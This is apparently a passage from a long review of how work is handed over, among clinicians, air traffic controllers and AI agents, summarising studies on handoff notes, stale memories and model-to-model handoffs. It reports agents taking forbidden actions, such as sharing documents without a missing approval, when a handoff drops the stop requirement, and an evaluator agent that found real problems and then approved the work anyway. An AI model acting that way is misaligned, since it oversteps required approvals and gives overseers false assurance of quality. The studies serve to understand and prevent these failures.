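Nobody seems to have repeated the battalion exercise with agents. The closest experiments test a narrower failure, where a handoff still mentions an unmet requirement but the next agent no longer treats it as a reason to stop. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used invented office tasks, such as sharing a document outside the company. In each task, an agent with access to all the records found that something, usually an approval, was missing. A model then wrote a handoff, and another agent chose an action without seeing the full rules.

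The first agent identified the missing requirement in all 1,296 runs of the main experiment. When the handoff kept the requirement unchanged, the last agent never took a forbidden action. The researchers also had models write handoffs that shortened the record, fitted it into an existing plan or left the matter for someone else to settle. Depending on the method, 28% to 97% of these handoffs weakened or lost the requirement, and the last agent took a forbidden action in up to 61% of the runs.

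Sun and colleagues describe such a requirement with four fields. An agent that has to leave the library's old catalogue alone for now could write:

> The old catalogue must not be deleted until somebody has tested the backup, which nobody has done yet. The library's IT manager is responsible for this. In the meantime, the fallback is to keep both catalogues and ask her to test the backup.

The stop status forbids an action, and the prerequisite is the condition that would lift the ban. The owner is the person who can settle the matter, and the fallback is what the successor may do meanwhile. To see which fields mattered, the researchers took 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, restored some or all of the fields, and ran each version twice.

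| Fields put back | Agent recognised the requirement | Agent took a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| All four | 99.2% | 0% |
| All but stop status | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| All but prerequisite | 90.6% | 0% |
| All but owner | 92.2% | 0% |
| All but fallback | 91.4% | 0% |

The stop status accounted for most of the effect. In a related test on freshly written handoffs, adding only the stop status cut forbidden actions from 81% to zero, while adding only the prerequisite reduced them to 73%. So an agent could learn which approval was missing and still go ahead.

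The experiment's design partly explains the size of these effects. The last agent had instructions to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to stop for mere caveats, so an agent that went ahead was often following them. The repairs also did more than add information, because restoring the fallback replaced the handoff's recommended action with a permitted one. The experiment is better evidence of what a weakened note can cause than of how often agents misjudge one on their own.

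Instructions to the reader can prevent the harm without repairing the note. When Sun and colleagues told the last agent to check for authorisation, it took a forbidden action in only 1.6% of runs, but 95% of the handoffs were still damaged. If that agent passed the same handoff on, another agent without the instruction could take the forbidden action. A developer who looked only at the final action would not know that the handoff was damaged.

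DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning mode on, took forbidden actions in 58% of its runs. GPT-5.4 mini took none, although 23% of the handoffs in its runs had lost or weakened the requirement.

The company commanders and the agents both failed to see what a text required of them. The commanders had an adequate statement but mostly did not use it, whereas the agents used the text they had, which no longer contained a clear order to stop.

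### Trusting what is out of date

A statement that was correct when written can be wrong by the time someone reads it. Hospital staff often copy notes forward with such statements still in them, because checking every line takes time. A date helps only readers who know how to interpret it. For example, the nautical day in old ships' logs began at noon. Agents can check every line without tiring, yet they also rely on old information when newer information is in front of them.

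Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested this with STALE, a benchmark of 400 invented conversation histories between a user and an assistant. In one example, the user mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, a broken leg. The user never says the cycling has stopped, so the assistant has to infer it. Other changes are more direct, as when someone who lived in Seattle sets up electricity for a new flat in Portland.

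The researchers asked three questions about each history. For the cyclist, the first was whether the user still cycles to work. The second was a request for a bicycle maintenance plan, worded as if the user still rode every day. The third was a request for a commuting plan, with no mention of the bicycle or the leg.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of all the questions correctly, and GPT-5.4 answered 15.7%. The table also gives results for CUPMEM, a memory system that Chao and colleagues built. "Direct" means the new information concerned the same fact as the old, and "indirect" means it concerned something else on which the old fact depended.

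| Type of question | Gemini, direct | Gemini, indirect | CUPMEM, direct | CUPMEM, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the old fact still true? | 92% | 69% | 91% | 89% |
| Request that assumes the old fact | 30% | 14% | 78% | 75% |
| Ordinary request | 71% | 55% | 32% | 43% |

Gemini usually recognized that a fact was out of date when asked about it, but seldom objected when a user's request assumed it was still true. This is the closest measurement of whether agents accept another person's conclusion without checking it. The test may make the models look worse than they are, because someone with a broken leg can still want a maintenance plan, and an assistant that simply wrote one would fail. The conclusions the assistant is supposed to draw from some of the histories are also debatable. In one, it should infer that the user has left Portland because they found a desert scorpion in a boot,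 which could happen on holiday.

Separate memory systems, which store past conversations and search them when needed, mostly did no better than the models alone. When the researchers asked directly about the old fact, LightMem, the best existing system, found the new information in about three quarters of cases but still got more than half of those wrong. Its weakness was in updating old memories when new information arrived. Its search found the contradicted memory in 60.5% of cases, but the system marked only 3.3% of those memories as needing an update.

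People can also be slow to revise earlier judgments. In *The influence of a tentative diagnosis on the identification of features*, a thesis on how clinicians read signs of illness in patients' appearance, suggesting a diagnosis changed which signs the clinicians reported. Suggesting a second, competing diagnosis had a large effect on their conclusion but did not lead them to reinterpret the signs. An agent that knows about the broken leg and still recommends a cycling route makes a similar mistake, because it has accepted the new fact without revising the recommendation that depends on it.

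The models' errors may resemble the clinicians' only on the surface. Chao and colleagues examined two Qwen models and found little sign that the models connected the new conversation with the old one before the question arrived. The models tended to attend more to the newer conversation when they answered correctly. This suggests that the models failed to combine two texts, whereas the clinicians had already settled on a way of seeing the patient.

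CUPMEM makes the comparison as soon as new information arrives. A model reviews the older memories that the new information might affect and decides whether to keep, replace or retire each one, or mark it as unresolved. With this system, the overall score of GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, rose from 8.7% to 68.0%. It still did worse than Gemini on ordinary requests, so keeping memories up to date does not guarantee that an agent will use them.

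An outdated memory can be retired without being deleted. *PACMI* (2026), which proposes a system for handling outdated memories, notes that they may remain valid as historical records. "41 of 60 import tests pass" will always be true of session 7, and a successor may want it to see when a test began to fail. *PACMI* also proposes that an agent re-examine related memories when one changes. To do this, the agent needs a record of which memories depend on which.

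STALE covers everyday conversations with models from spring 2026 or earlier, and nobody seems to have run the same test on the progress files of working agents. A successor in a software project can rerun the tests and update an old count, but it can't check a line like "The librarian wants all duplicates kept" that way. That line may have stopped being true the day after she said it.

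## Questions, read-back and checks when work changes hands

A successor who doubts that the librarian still wants every duplicate kept could ask whoever wrote the note. In many workplaces, the two meet for a few minutes when the work changes hands. The successor can ask questions, both can look at the work together, and everyone can see when the successor takes over.

### Handoffs in four control rooms

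Patterson, Roth and colleagues (2004), in *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, reanalysed notes from more than 400 hours of observation at NASA's space shuttle mission control, two Canadian nuclear power plants, a US railway dispatch centre and an ambulance dispatch centre in Toronto. They looked for 21 strategies that might make handoffs safer or quicker, and found 19 of them in at least one setting.

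All the handoffs were face-to-face conversations that typically took one to 15 minutes. Incoming workers also checked the state of things themselves. Nuclear operators "walk the board", checking the displays and alarms on the control panels. In every setting except ambulance dispatch, incoming workers read the latest log entries before the conversation. The outgoing worker could then skip whatever the incoming one could already see. Ambulance dispatchers normally didn't tell each other where the ambulances were, because an on-screen map showed that. They talked about cases where the map was wrong or couldn't show the problem, such as a broken stretcher.

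Mission control was the only setting where the observers saw outgoing workers routinely pass on their opinion of the current plans. One outgoing controller told the incoming controller that the crew should switch off a power unit with a hydraulic leak during the return to Earth, although the decision at the time was to leave it on. The incoming controller could then argue for switching it off if anyone reopened the question.

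Workers also made it clear who was in charge. At the power plants and the dispatch centres, the incoming worker took over the seat at the desk, and dispatchers also took over the headphones. One dispatcher said it was "almost insulting" for a colleague to plug in before the handoff was complete. Outgoing workers finished short jobs before they left. Once, at mission control, workers delayed the handoff for several hours because nobody had yet diagnosed a fault in a power unit.

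Mission controllers also worked side by side for an hour, so the outgoing controller could correct misunderstandings that showed only in the successor's actions. Colleagues could hear many of the briefings over the audio system and might notice mistakes too.

The observers never saw anyone cover topics in a fixed order or do a read-back. Ohio State University's *Strategies Could Make For Safer Shift Changes At Hospitals* (2004) reports that this surprised the researchers, because experts had recommended read-back. These observations don't show whether read-back helps, because Patterson and colleagues did not measure whether any of the strategies worked, and the observers had taken their notes for other studies. The I-PASS results don't show this either, because hospitals introduced its read-back step together with the rest of the programme.

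### The air traffic controllers' checklist

US air traffic controllers follow a written procedure when one takes over from another in the middle of live traffic. FAA's *Standard Operating Practice (SOP) for the Transfer of Position Responsibility* (2014) explains that controllers often forget information or cover it incompletely, and that major problems occur when they rely heavily on memory without routines or reminders. The procedure has four steps:

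1. Preview. The incoming controller works through a checklist, reads the status displays, listens to the radio and watches the traffic, then tells the outgoing controller that the briefing can begin.
2. Briefing. The outgoing controller explains anything unusual that the displays don't show, describes the traffic, and gives the communication status of every known aircraft. The incoming controller asks questions until the situation is clear.
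3. Transfer. The incoming controller indicates that he or she has taken over, and the outgoing controller notes the time.
4. Review. The incoming controller checks the information again. The outgoing controller stays to look through the checklist and written notes for anything they missed, and to see whether the colleague needs help.

Both controllers are equally responsible for a complete and accurate briefing. The outgoing controller must pass on everything relevant, and the incoming one must resolve any questions before accepting the position. The review would also catch a late entry like the inspector's in the Houston hangar, because the controller who made it would have to tell the successor before signing off.

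The FAA has revised the procedure over the years. The FAA's *Document Change Proposal/Briefing Sheet* (2011) describes a revision made after several incidents in which controllers lost communication with aircraft. Under the FAA's *Air Traffic Control* (2026), in force since 9 July, controllers must keep the checklist displayed throughout the briefing. The Iranian study of operating room checklists is consistent with this. The FAA documents don't measure how much the procedure helps, and the 2014 version has no read-back step.

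It seems sensible to separate reading from talking in a handoff. Flying's *Changing of the Guard* describes how the incoming controller first reads about the airport's status, staffing and conditions alone on an information display. The two controllers can then focus their conversation on what has just changed and what needs explaining.

### How seldom people ask

Incoming doctors often say very little. Harms, Stukker and colleagues (2025), in *Medical handovers*, filmed 12 simulated handoffs at a Dutch teaching hospital. Pairs of doctors in training stood beside a manikin with a working monitor, and one handed over a patient based on a real intensive-care case. Each doctor handed over once and received once. The handoffs took four to seven minutes.

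The incoming doctors responded 206 times with only a word or two, such as "yes" or "okay". They never asked a question while the outgoing doctors gave the patient's name and age, the reason for admission, the medical history and the events leading up to admission, even though the outgoing doctors paused between pieces of information.

Most of the questions came at the end, during the list of tasks or just after it. In six handoffs the outgoing doctor invited them, and in the other six the incoming doctor began asking without an invitation. One incoming doctor didn't ask about the patient's allergies until then. Incoming doctors sometimes asked for a detail during the discussion of the patient's current condition, but they often had to interrupt to do so. One interrupted to have the results of a heart tracing repeated, probably after missing them while taking notes.

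Harms and colleagues suggest that training should build on the moments when doctors already expect questions. This would be easy to introduce, but it would leave the first half of the handoff unchanged, so a doctor who doesn't follow the patient's history would still have to remember their question until the end. The researchers also didn't report whether doctors who asked more questions understood more.

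Earlier research on real wards is mixed. Randell, Wilson and Woodward (2011), in *The importance of the verbal shift handover report*, watched 48 handoffs on three English wards and reviewed other studies. Some of those studies describe a real exchange between the two sides, while others, of both doctors and nurses, found that questions were rare. The setting may matter. One study suggested that bedside handoffs prompt questions that would not come up elsewhere. In another, researchers projected the junior doctors' handwritten summary onto the wall, and colleagues seemed to ask more questions because they noticed items the speaker had skipped. The junior doctors were less happy about it, since senior doctors could now see what they had written.

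Nurses miss talking to each other at handoff when written or taped reports replace the conversation. At one hospital, electronic records were supposed to replace the spoken report, but incoming nurses read the records and then still updated each other aloud. In *Barriers and facilitators to nursing handoffs* (2010), 20 nurses discussed taped and written reports, and one problem that emerged was the limited opportunity to ask questions.

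### Fresh eyes

A shift change can also expose mistakes. Emily Patterson told Ohio State University that someone who has worked on a problem for a while may have fixated on one solution, and that bringing in a new person can help break that fixation. Randell and colleagues, citing a 2003 paper by Wears and colleagues, also say that incoming staff can identify problems because they see the situation afresh.

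There is less evidence of how often this happens. In 16 handoffs at mission control, the controllers asked 75 questions. Eight of these, an average of one for every two handoffs, were meant to detect errors, such as "Do you know that for sure?" The others opened a topic, asked for more detail or confirmed what the speaker had said. The count doesn't show how many errors the questions uncovered.

A successor's fresh view may not last long. Doctors in the experiments on suggested diagnoses leaned towards the suggestion, and a predecessor who explains what is wrong with a patient or a machine is also making a suggestion. A successor who looks at the work before hearing the explanation should have a better chance of noticing something that doesn't fit. The FAA's procedure follows this order, although the stated reason is to save work during the briefing.

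### Testing the work first

An agent can't question a predecessor whose session is over, but it can inspect the work. The harness Anthropic described in November 2025 starts each new session with a fixed routine. The agent checks which folder it is in, reads the progress file, the feature list and the recent git history, and chooses an unfinished feature. Then it starts the application with a script the first agent left and runs a basic test before writing any code.

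This is the agent's version of walking the board. If the progress file describes the login page as working but the test shows an error, the agent learns this before it builds on the page. The routine depends on files that an earlier session could have damaged. According to AI Engineer (2026), which runs conferences for software developers, Anthropic's team kept the feature list in JSON, a strict data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite it than ordinary formatted text, though damage is still possible.

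In a later harness, Anthropic gave the testing to a separate agent, which clicked through the running application as a user would. Before each stretch of work, this evaluator and the agent writing the code exchanged files until they agreed on what would count as done. For one level editor, the agreement had 27 criteria. The exchange was much like a shift briefing, except that it took place before the work began.

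The developer compared this harness with a single agent on a request for a program that makes retro video games. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but the characters did not respond when he tried to play. The full harness produced a game he could play, at more than 20 times the cost. It also had a planning agent, so the improvement can't be credited to the evaluator alone. Early on, the evaluator would find a real problem, then dismiss it as unimportant and approve the work. With the newer Opus 4.6, the developer found the evaluator worth the cost only on tasks near the limit of what the model could do alone.

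Tests show whether the work functions, but the successor needs some account of the earlier session to learn why the predecessor did it that way or what else it tried.

### Which model takes over from which

*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of that account a successor should get. The paper considers developers who change models halfway through a task because a cheap model is struggling or an expensive one has finished the hard part. The tests paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol.

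The agents worked on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The researchers made the switch at seven different points, in both directions, for a total of 58,000 runs including those without a switch. The successor always kept the edited files and the original task description. It also received one of the following:

- the full record of the earlier work
- a summary written by the predecessor
- a summary that the successor wrote itself from the full record
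- nothing, except a sentence explaining that another agent had worked on the task

The table gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task. Each column covers only tasks where the first model was still working at the switch, so the results for a model working alone differ between columns.

| What the successor had | Haiku to Opus | Luna to Sol | Opus to Haiku | Sol to Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
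| Weaker model alone | 60.7% ($0.40) | 58.7% ($0.06) | 54.6% ($0.41) | 63.6% ($0.05) |
| Stronger model alone | 79.2% ($0.72) | 83.7% ($0.47) | 75.8% ($0.85) | 85.8% ($0.47) |
| Full record | 69.2% ($1.61) | 67.5% ($0.36) | 65.6% ($0.51) | 81.0% ($0.41) |
| Predecessor's summary | 71.8% ($0.75) | 68.8% ($0.27) | 66.8% ($0.52) | 79.8% ($0.43) |
| Successor's own summary | 69.6% ($0.98) | 68.8% ($0.43) | 63.7% ($0.53) | 80.4% ($0.42) |
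| Files only | 72.4% ($0.81) | 79.7% ($0.50) | 60.9% ($0.59) | 75.4% ($0.43) |

Ganz and colleagues express each result as the share of the gap between the two models that the handoff recovers. With *P* for the share of tasks solved after the handoff, *W* for the weaker model alone and *S* for the stronger one alone,

recovery = (*P* − *W*) / (*S* − *W*)

In the table, Opus with Haiku's full record recovered (69.2 − 60.7) / (79.2 − 60.7), or 46%, of the gap. The reported figure is 47% because it averages the shares calculated at each switch point. Sol recovered 36% with Luna's full record, but 84% with the files alone.

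Strong successors did better without the weaker model's record than with the full record. The share of tasks solved rose by 3.1 percentage points for Opus (95% interval 1.3 to 5.0) and 12.2 points for Sol (9.2 to 15.4). Weak successors did worse without the stronger model's record, with drops of 4.7 points for Haiku and 5.6 points for Luna.

Opus would have done better still by discarding Haiku's work at the switch and starting again. That cost an average of $0.90, including the money already spent on Haiku, while continuing with the full record cost $1.61 and solved fewer tasks. For the GPT pair, continuing with the record was cheaper than starting again ($0.36 against $0.51) but solved far fewer tasks.

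Opus cost more with Haiku's whole history than with Haiku's summary because it had to process that history at every step, which made each step cost 2.2 times as much. Haiku and Luna cost more without a record than with a summary because they took 1.6 and 2.0 times as many steps, probably to work out again what the stronger model had already found.

The researchers suspected that a strong model might be anchored by the weaker model's wrong turns. A long history can also harm a model by itself, but that probably isn't the whole explanation, because Luna's runs were much shorter than Haiku's (about 14 steps against 80), yet Sol improved far more than Opus without the record. The set-up may also contribute, because the successor received the earlier work as its own history, with no sign that the model had changed. When the researchers told Opus about the change, its share of solved tasks rose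 only from 69.3% to 70.5%.

The results don't support having the successor write its own summary of the record. With the Claude models, the predecessor's summary led to slightly more solved tasks in both directions, by 2.2 and 3.0 points, and with the GPT models it made no clear difference which model wrote the summary. A successor that summarises the record before it starts work doesn't yet know what it will need. When the successor is the stronger model, it also has to read the entire record once at its higher price.

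The advice to drop a weak model's record may not apply outside coding. In conversations where the user revealed a task's requirements bit by bit, Opus recovered 86% of the gap when it took over with Haiku's full history, whereas Haiku recovered 31% when it took over from Opus. Only the last model sees the complete task in these conversations, so it helps if that model is the stronger one. On difficult web searches, Sol recovered 95.8% of the gap with Luna's record, but this cost more than starting again. The researchers tried only the full record on these tasks.

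In KC and Budathoki's study of handoff debt, a Qwen agent taking over from another Qwen agent solved a few more tasks with the raw record than without it. This may not conflict with Ganz and colleagues' results, because the two Qwen agents were equally capable and Ganz and colleagues didn't test a model taking over from itself. They also ran each task only once per condition.

### A log to consult

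A successor can also keep the record outside its context window and look things up when it needs to. *AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026; not the Li behind HSC-Bench) compared this with putting the full history into the successor's context. The record is a log file with one entry for each turn, containing the predecessor's response, its commands and their results. The successor starts a new session with the task, the edited files, the log's location and advice to read the last entries first.

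The weaker model was Qwen 3.8 27B, which can run on a powerful desktop computer. The stronger models were GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. They worked on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a varied set of command-line tasks, and DeepSWE v1.1, a set of long software tasks. The handoff came 30% or 75% of the way through the first model's run.

When a strong model took over from Qwen, the log led to more solved tasks in 10 of 12 comparisons and the same number in one. It also cost less in 11. At the later handoff on DeepSWE, Kimi solved 50.4% of tasks with the log, at $2.52 each, and 37.2% with the full history in its context, at $5.76 each. Kimi solved 73.5% when it worked alone.

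When a weaker model took over from a stronger one, the results depended on the stronger model. After GLM or Kimi, Qwen did better with the full history than with the log in seven of eight comparisons, and equally well in the eighth. After GPT-5.6 Sol, it did better with the log in three of four comparisons. Li and colleagues suspect this is because GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't reveal its full reasoning, so its history contains less for a weaker model to follow.

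These results mostly agree with those of Ganz and colleagues. A strong successor does better when it can ignore most of a weak model's record, while a weak successor usually benefits from having the stronger model's reasoning.

### Choosing the moment

Mission control delayed one transfer until someone had diagnosed a fault, and agents seem to benefit from similar delays. Li and colleagues looked at tasks that Qwen failed after one handoff but solved when the stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, worked a little longer before handing over. One task was to fit peaks to a set of measurements. When Qwen took over early, it fitted them on the wrong scale. By the next handoff point, GPT-5.6 Sol had worked out how to convert the scale, and Qwen succeeded.

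From such cases they drew three signs that the work is ready to hand over: a working version or other real product exists, a test or inspection has given useful feedback, and only a limited job remains, such as a repair or a final check. The feedback can be negative. In another case, the stronger model had only located the fault in a file-compression program, and Qwen then solved the task by rewriting the faulty part.

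Models are poor at choosing when to hand over. The researchers described the signs of a suitable moment and asked the stronger model to hand over once it recognised them. On DeepSWE's 113 tasks, Kimi never did so, GLM did so on six, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so on all of them but saved less than a third of the cost. So they trained a small model, AgentBaton, to read the work after every turn and decide whether to hand over. It learned from 4,000 runs in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had either marked a suitable handoff point or indicated that there was none.

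AgentBaton cut costs by an average of 65.9% across 11 pairs of models, though this counts Qwen as free because a user could run it locally. In 12 of the 22 combinations of model pair and benchmark, the pair solved more tasks than the stronger model alone or fell short of that model's score by less than 5%. The losses were larger in the other 10. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.1% of the DeepSWE tasks alone and 60.2% when it handed over to Qwen.

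Handing over at the same well-chosen percentage of every run gave accuracy similar to the detector's, but an agent can't do this in practice because it doesn't know in advance how long its run will be. Handing over after a fixed number of turns is practical, but it solved fewer tasks than AgentBaton.

Some pairs did better than either model alone. On DeepSWE, Claude Opus 5 solved 67.3% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Luna solved 60.2%, but when Opus handed over to Luna they solved 76.1%. Four of the five stronger models got better results when Luna finished their work. This may be similar to the benefit people get from fresh eyes, although Luna had the full history from most of these models in its context, including their conclusions. Each task also had a two-hour limit, so a faster successor may have finished work that the slower model had no time to complete.
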